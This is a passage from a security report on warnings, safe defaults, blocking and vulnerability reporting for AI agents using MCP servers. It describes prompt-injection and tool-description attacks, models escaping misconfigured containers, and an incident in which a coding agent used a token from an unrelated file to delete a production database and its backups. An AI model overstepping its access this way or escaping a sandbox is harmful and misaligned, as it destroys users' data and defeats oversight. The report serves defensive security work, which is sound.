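Better warnings for new connections don't help with the keys and servers that people have already set up. Someone has to contact the owners, and security researchers have tried this on a large scale with owners of vulnerable computers.

For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of organisations about faults in their networks, such as industrial control systems exposed to the internet. They varied the recipient, the amount of detail and the language of the message, then monitored the systems for several weeks and compared them with systems whose owners they had not contacted. Messages worked best when they went directly to the network's registered contact and included the details in the text. These messages significantly increased the number of fixes, but most recipients still did nothing, and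 many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem, and sending the notice again did not help.

Many notices never arrive. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) reports that only 2,064 of 35,832 notices about vulnerable websites reached anyone.

Website owners read 5.8% of the notices, and when they read one, the chance of a fix was about 40%. Together these rates imply that roughly 2% of the notices led to a fix. After a month, 74.5% of the websites were still open to attack, a marginal improvement over sites that received no notice.

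The main obstacle in that campaign was reaching the right person. The maker of a host application could do this more easily, because it can show a message in the program that the owner opens every day. It would still face the problem that most people who receive a notice don't fix the fault.

### Changing the default instead

Amazon's S3 service stores customers' files online in containers called buckets, and many companies exposed private records by making a bucket public. In 2017 Amazon emailed warnings to customers who had public buckets and added a prominent warning label to those buckets in its control panel. Since April 2023 it has blocked public access to every new bucket unless the owner allows it.

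The new default protects people who never read a label or an email, but it is hard to measure how many leaks it has prevented. Amazon had already released a tool for blocking public access in 2018, so some customers were protected before 2023, and the new default didn't alter existing buckets. A count of exposed buckets therefore wouldn't isolate the default's effect. The S3 case shows that a large company could make the safe setting standard without ending legitimate public use, but it is weak evidence of how much more a default achieves than a warning.

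Firefox's dialog for accepting a faulty certificate had a box, ticked by default, that made the exception permanent. Akhawe and Felt found that people unticked it 21.3% of the time, so they kept the default nearly four times in five. Some of them presumably wanted a permanent exception, but they probably hadn't all thought about it.

A restrictive default causes little trouble when few people need the riskier setting. Most storage buckets never need to be public, and most agents' keys never need permission to delete a database. But a coding agent needs web access to look up documentation. If a host disabled web access whenever an agent could read private files, many users would turn it back on the same day and learn to treat the safe setting as an obstacle.

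### When a warning is worth showing

The evidence suggests that warnings work best when they are rare, specific, shown to someone who can act on them, and paired with a safer option that still does the job. None of these studies tested all four conditions together. Only Anthropic's study involved an agent, and it tested approval prompts, not setup warnings. The safer option has the best support because Gorski and colleagues assigned their warning at random, though they had only 11 cases. The evidence for rarity comes mostly from comparing people or warnings that also differed in other ways.

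In the first section's example, a user connects a file server and then a web search server. When the user adds the search server, the host could warn, "Text on a web page could make this agent send out files from your Desktop folder." It could also offer to run searches in a separate session that has no access to the files. That would suit someone who wants to look up a recipe, but not someone who wants the agent to check a private report against public sources. The second user would have to choose between accepting the risk and approving each search, and a warning can only make that choice clearer.

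The person who sees the warning may also be unable to follow it. At a large company, a developer can often add a server but has to ask a database administrator for a key with less access. If that takes three days, most developers will probably keep using the key they have. The warning would be more useful if it also went to the administrator, or if the developer could create a read-only key without asking.

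Designers must also decide how long a product should remember a user's answer to a warning. In 2013 Firefox remembered certificate exceptions permanently, while Chrome asked every time, which may have tired its users out. Gorski and colleagues cite a field study of Chrome users and a brain-scan study, both of which concluded that the risk of habituation falls after a week. These findings suggest a middle course, in which a host repeats a warning after a week or more if the danger remains, and sooner if the connections change.

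### The case for blocking

Where a warning is likely to fail, a product can refuse the connection or action. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied this approach by cutting vulnerable systems off from the network until somebody fixed them. They did this because notices had produced disappointing results. The notices often didn't reach the right person, and that person had little incentive to act. Quarantine solves both problems, because an owner who loses the connection will notice and want it back.

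Browsers block some connections too. In 2013 about 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings gave the user no way to continue. These protected sites such as Google and PayPal, where a certificate error was much more likely to mean an attack. The equivalent for agents would be to block a short list of set-ups that are nearly always mistakes, such as giving an agent a key that can delete both a live database and its only backups.

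A block also works on people who are tired or in a hurry, but its mistakes cost more than a warning's. Suppose an automated check wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, as Anthropic's did, and that its mistakes are independent. In a session with 200 actions, the chance of at least one wrong block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Wrong blocks are tolerable in Claude Code's auto mode because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A wrong block at setup is more disruptive because no agent is running yet, so a person has to find the alternative.

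People who can't get their work done look for a way around the obstacle. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Auto mode is itself designed never to approve sending secrets or code to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command personally. Leaving auto mode restores any broad permission rules the user had saved, so one blocked action can lead to a session with less protection than before.

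Security researchers also disagree about what should block risky actions. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quotes Willison as unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection, because they don't give the same answer every time. He prefers a sandbox that restricts file and network access by fixed rules. He also points out that auto mode lets an agent install, without review, the packages a project lists, so its check wouldn't stop a compromised package.

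Sandboxes have to be set up correctly as well. The newsletter describes research by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which leading models reliably escaped from containers with common configuration errors, and from some harder ones about 40% of the time. Owners would see no difference between a sandbox with such an error and a sound one, so sandboxes need the same kind of audit as the connections inside them.

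A block disrupts people's work much less when it stops only the dangerous part. In 2013, when a web page included material from a known malicious source, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, which many people ignored. Firefox removed only the malicious part and displayed the rest, so the user had no decision to make and no reason to look for a way around the block. A host could similarly withhold a database server's delete tool from an agent and leave the server's other tools available. The developer could still ask for an account summary, and would notice the restriction only when trying to delete something.

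## Who is expected to warn, and how do incidents get reported?

A host shows a warning or withholds a tool only if its developers think this is their job, and companies disagree about whose job it is. In April 2026, the security company OX started a public dispute about this by criticising the software kits that most developers use to build MCP applications.

### The OX Security dispute

To start a local server, an application gives the kit a command and its arguments, like the `command` and `args` fields in the first section's example, and the kit runs the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that the kit runs it even if it has nothing to do with MCP. The kit reports an error only afterwards, when no server answers.

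This does little harm on a laptop whose owner typed the command, since the owner could have run it anyway. But some companies run websites where customers build agents and enter the details of the servers they want. If the site passes those details to the kit unchecked, a customer can run any command on the company's machines. OX says it did this on six live platforms. It also found 915 copies of LangFlow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, on the open internet, and says a stranger could take one over without logging in.

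OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates that there are up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. OX confirmed 7,374, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that takes OX's side and promotes its author's own security product.

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to OX, Anthropic replied that running the command was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a secure default. (Stdio, or standard input and output, is the channel a host uses to exchange text with a local server.) ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes a further reply, that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building agents, also called the behaviour expected and said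 that application authors must check input from outsiders.

OX's best argument is that "developers are not security engineers". Tens of thousands of them use the kits, and a safer default would reach them all. Without one, OX had to make more than 30 separate reports to get individual products fixed. Even developers who know about the danger can fail to prevent it. The makers of Flowise, another tool for building agents, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters from what users typed. OX got past this in one step because one of the permitted programs could launch others.

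Anthropic's best argument is that a tool launcher has to launch programs. A kit that ran only approved programs couldn't run a server a developer had written that morning. The kit receives only text, which doesn't show whether the developer wrote the command or a stranger sent it. Only whoever deploys the application knows that. The Model Context Protocol project's disclosure policy also states that a malicious local server can run any code "by virtue of being run", and that the stdio connection is not a sandbox.

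The argument that the user gave permission is weaker. It applies when someone approves a change to a configuration file on their own computer. On a public website, the person entering the command may be the attacker, and nobody asks the company that owns the machine. OX also reports that Windsurf's agent could be tricked into adding a server to its own configuration, and that the server then ran without any approval. Permission offers little protection on a laptop either. Delimarsky, who wrote the protocol's rule on one-click installation, says one remaining risk is that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning.

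OX proposed several changes to the kits, including a list of permitted programs. But OX's own success against Flowise suggests that such a list would fail whenever it included a program that can start others. Having the user pick from a list of complete commands would be much safer. This would suit a website that offers ten known servers, but not a desktop application that has to accept any server its owner installs.

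Another proposal was a setting called `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, which developers would have to switch on before the kit would run a command that could vary. This resembles the encryption library's warning in the previous section, which most programmers acted on. However, the kit can't detect where text came from, so it would probably have to require the setting for harmless commands too, and developers would soon copy it from examples without thinking.

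A source code scanner can often trace the text to its origin. OX has added a rule to its scanner that flags code in which a user's input reaches the launch command. That seems a better place for the warning, although only developers who run the scanner will see it.

After OX's first report, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio connections, but the kits did not change. Few developers read a security policy while they are writing code. A warning beside the launch function in every example would have taken almost no effort and reached more developers. In its list of ten affected products, OX marks three as patched and six only as reported.

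OX addressed its demands to Anthropic. But going by the date in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*, the company had given up ownership of the protocol a month before OX got in touch.

### Why issuers, registries and employers may not act

A service that issues credentials could state on its token page that a token can delete data, and could make tokens expire by default. Both changes would take little work to build. The bigger drawback for the service is that some customers will give up at the extra step, while most of the benefit goes to others.

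Suppose, with invented numbers, that an issuer has 10,000 customers, that one in 2,000 loses $50,000 each year through an overly broad token, and that a clear warning would prevent half of these losses. The warning would save customers

0.5 × (10,000 / 2,000) × $50,000 = $125,000 a year.

If a warning prevents $125,000 in customer losses and costs the issuer $40,000 in abandoned sign-ups, it is well worth having overall. But if only a tenth of those losses come back to the issuer, through refunds and lost business, the issuer saves just $12,500 and is worse off for adding the warning. A famous incident changes this calculation. Railway introduced its delay on deletions only after PocketOS's founder had told millions of people about his company's incident.

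Credential issuers can't fix everything on their own pages. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), users of GitHub's MCP server grant it blanket access, which may cover all their public and private repositories. GitHub already offers narrower tokens, so the set-up instructions matter more here than GitHub's own pages. For servers that hold a second authorisation at another service, the Model Context Protocol guidance calls for a consent page that lists the specific scopes requested there, which would show users access that the host can't see.

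Registries, the catalogues where people find MCP servers, could show each publisher's identity and each package's age. OX uploaded a test version of a malicious server to eleven registries, and nine accepted it. OX wants registries to require a security declaration signed by a verified developer. That would make it harder to pose as a company such as Postmark, but it wouldn't stop a developer who uses a real name and later adds a malicious line of code. A registry also has reasons to keep its checks light. It attracts users by listing many servers, reviewing them costs money, and users may blame it for anything harmful it approved.

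Employers have the strongest incentive, because they bear the loss. They can keep a list of the servers their staff use and require an administrator's approval for broad grants. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, reports that Microsoft issues short-lived tokens with minimal access even for traffic that never leaves the company. He also describes gateways, checkpoints that every call to an MCP server passes through. A gateway can record each tool's definition and raise an alarm when it changes.

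A gateway would not have protected PocketOS, because its agent sent the request directly to Railway without using MCP. The NSA recommends filtering all outgoing connections, which covers such requests, but a company that hosts its database with Railway would probably have allowed connections to Railway's address. Small companies may also have nobody to run these controls, and managers see the delays that approvals cause without seeing the incidents they prevent.

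### From a report to a scanner rule

People who find a flaw in ordinary software have an established way to warn its other users. For MCP's official software development kits, the finder reports the flaw privately through GitHub. The maintainers decide whether it is a vulnerability and check whether the kits for other programming languages share it. GitHub then assigns a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The maintainers try to release fixes and advisories for all affected kits together. Each advisory names the affected versions, and scanner makers turn it into a detection rule.

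One such flaw, CVE-2025-49596, let attackers run code through MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers. The developers fixed it in version 0.14.1, so a scanner needs only a simple test:

```
if package is "MCP Inspector" and version is below 0.14.1:
    report CVE-2025-49596
```

Almost any computer can run this test instantly, and the result is nearly always right.

Maintainers usually dismiss vulnerability reports about configurations that are unsafe but intended. The Model Context Protocol project keeps a list of intentional behaviours that it does not treat as vulnerabilities. For example, finders should file a fault as an ordinary bug if it only lets a local server crash its host, or the host crash the server. The fault remains in scope for a vulnerability report if an attacker can also reach the faulty code remotely or use it to escape a sandbox.

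Even if the maintainers accepted a report about a configuration, the scanner would have no faulty version to look for. The token worked as designed, so no version of Cursor or Railway was at fault in the way that MCP Inspector 0.14.0 was. A rule for that case has to check whether an agent can read a token and what the token permits, but scanners often can't determine what it permits.

Because the kits' maintainers treated the common cause of the vulnerabilities as intended behaviour, OX obtained CVE identifiers for applications built on the kits, but not for the kits themselves. A scanner can therefore detect an outdated copy of LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting to AI models, which has an identifier and a fix. But it won't detect the same mistake in a company's private application unless it also has a rule for that pattern in the code.

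A flaw with an identifier may still have no fix. Windsurf's flaw has an identifier, but OX lists the flaw only as reported. Without a fix, a scanner can recommend disabling a feature but not installing an update. OX's list also gives the same identifier to two products, Bisheng and Jaaz, so anyone who built scanner rules from the list would mislabel at least one of them.

Some reports stall much earlier. OX Security reported LangFlow's flaw on 11 January 2026 and got its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March, 66 days later. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, so a report about one of them may go unread. OX's *MCP Security Alert* lists a flaw that lets an attacker read local files through all versions of MarkItDown, a document converter. For this flaw, the alert records only "No CVE issued".

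Malicious packages have their own reporting route. The OSV database gave postmark-mcp an identifier the day after Koi's report, and nobody had to decide whether the theft was intended behaviour. There is no comparable shared list of unsafe agent configurations, though one is possible in principle. Cloud scanners already flag public storage buckets, even though these have no CVE identifier and the owner may have made them public on purpose.

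### What the AI Incident Database records

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, grouped by incident. The PocketOS deletion is incident 1469 and has three reports. One of them, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), reproduces a news article under its title, source and year. The tool, the model and the token's scope appear only in the article's text, so a program could not reliably extract them.

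The article also repeats Crane's mistake about Railway's tokens. A check based only on the article might lead people to believe that they can't narrow a token's scope, which would discourage them from trying.

To turn an incident into a check, the database would need separate fields for the facts that made it possible:

| Detail | What is known about PocketOS | Check it could support |
|---|---|---|
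| Credential and scope | A Railway token, created for managing domains, that could also delete volumes | Look for tokens with unneeded power to delete |
| Where the agent found it | A file unrelated to the task | Search every file the agent can read |
| Host, model and permission mode | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, in an unknown permission mode | Compare set-ups that share the same settings |
| Chance of undoing the damage | Immediate deletion that also took the attached backups | Ask for the date of the last restore from a separate copy |
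| Later changes | Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours | Lower the severity of the finding |

Software versions would matter most when a flaw in the software contributed to the incident. In the PocketOS case, details about the token's scope and the backups would be far more useful than Cursor's version number.

The last row is easy to forget, but somebody has to keep the entries up to date. Because of Railway's change, a check written in April 2026 would now overstate the danger.

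Getting the details of an incident is harder than designing the database fields. Usually only the victim and the vendors have them, and both may fear embarrassment or a lawsuit. News articles also tend to emphasise the model's behaviour over the settings. The PocketOS article, for example, spends a paragraph on the agent's confession. The database could accept partial records and mark unknown fields as unknown. A few dozen entries that properly recorded token scopes would show whether tokens that can delete backups cause repeated losses or PocketOS was an unusual case.

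### What the guidance asks for

NSA (2026) released its MCP guidance on 20 May, about a month after OX's report. The agency criticises MCP's design as "flexible and underspecified", which supports part of OX's complaint, but leaves most of the security work to the organisations that deploy the protocol. It recommends running tools in sandboxes with least privilege, logging every tool call, and keeping an inventory of agents and tools with their versions and known faults.

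The agency also advises organisations to scan their own networks regularly for MCP servers that lack a login or that nobody approved. These scans audit configuration, so they can find dangers that have no CVE identifier and that an inventory of only published vulnerabilities would miss.

The agency is particularly critical of approvals, because a server that a user already trusts can often gain new abilities without further approval. In one example, researchers built a server that showed a harmless description at installation and a malicious one after its second use. The server then made the agent expose the user's WhatsApp messages, which came through a separate, trusted server. The agency's guidance is not legally binding.

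OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes widely used lists of software risks. According to Dhamsania, its list for MCP puts mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets first. He adds that only two of the ten categories concern the text an agent reads, while the other eight concern the surrounding systems, such as credentials, scopes and identity. A developer who follows the list would therefore spend much of their effort on what an audit can check before an agent runs. OWASP's separate list for agentic applications includes tool misuse and the abuse of an agent's identity and privileges.

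The MCP specification has more force, because software that breaks one of its "MUST" rules does not conform to it. Its rules on authorisation have changed with every revision:

| Version | Main change to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 (launch) | No framework, so each developer decided |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to the server they are meant for |
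| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | The older automatic registration deprecated, and new checks on who issued a credential |

The June 2025 change stops a malicious server from obtaining a token meant for another service. The July 2026 revision deprecates the automatic registration that Zhou and colleagues found to be the most common source of flaws, but does not remove it, so servers may keep using it for years.

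One of the July rules requires clients to check which service issued an authorisation response, but only if the response names the service. According to Model Context Protocol, authorisation services "SHOULD" include their name and clients "MUST" check it if it is present, so a client has nothing to check when the name is missing. Dhamsania's summary of the rule leaves out this condition. A firmer rule in the same revision forbids clients from reusing credentials with a different authorisation service.

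These changes mostly affect who receives a token and do much less to limit what it permits. Authorisation also remains optional, so a server that accepts anyone can still conform to the specification. The rules apply to remote connections, whereas a local server normally takes its key from the `env` field, so four revisions have barely changed the setup in the first section's example.

### What the law requires

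The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is a binding law that covers hardware and software sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU. Under the text as adopted, from 11 September 2026 manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. From 11 December 2027, their products must also have a secure configuration by default, unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product.

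The Act would normally cover a code editor that people download. It may not cover a service that runs entirely on its provider's computers, although a manufacturer is also responsible for online processing that its product can't work without. A company that builds an MCP server into a product it sells has a manufacturer's duties, but somebody who publishes the same server for free, outside any business, does not. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines under the Act. The Agentic AI Foundation might be one of them.

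The reporting duty would cover some of the cases in this report much better than others. If criminals began exploiting a flaw in a code editor, its maker would have to report it. The deletion at PocketOS involved no attacker, so it would not count as an exploited vulnerability, and it is debatable whether it would count as a severe incident affecting the security of a product. The duty to provide secure defaults could matter more for agents because it doesn't depend on an attack. But the Act does not specify what a secure default is for an agent that needs a terminal and a web connection, and a manufacturer could argue, as Anthropic did about the kits, that its default is already secure.
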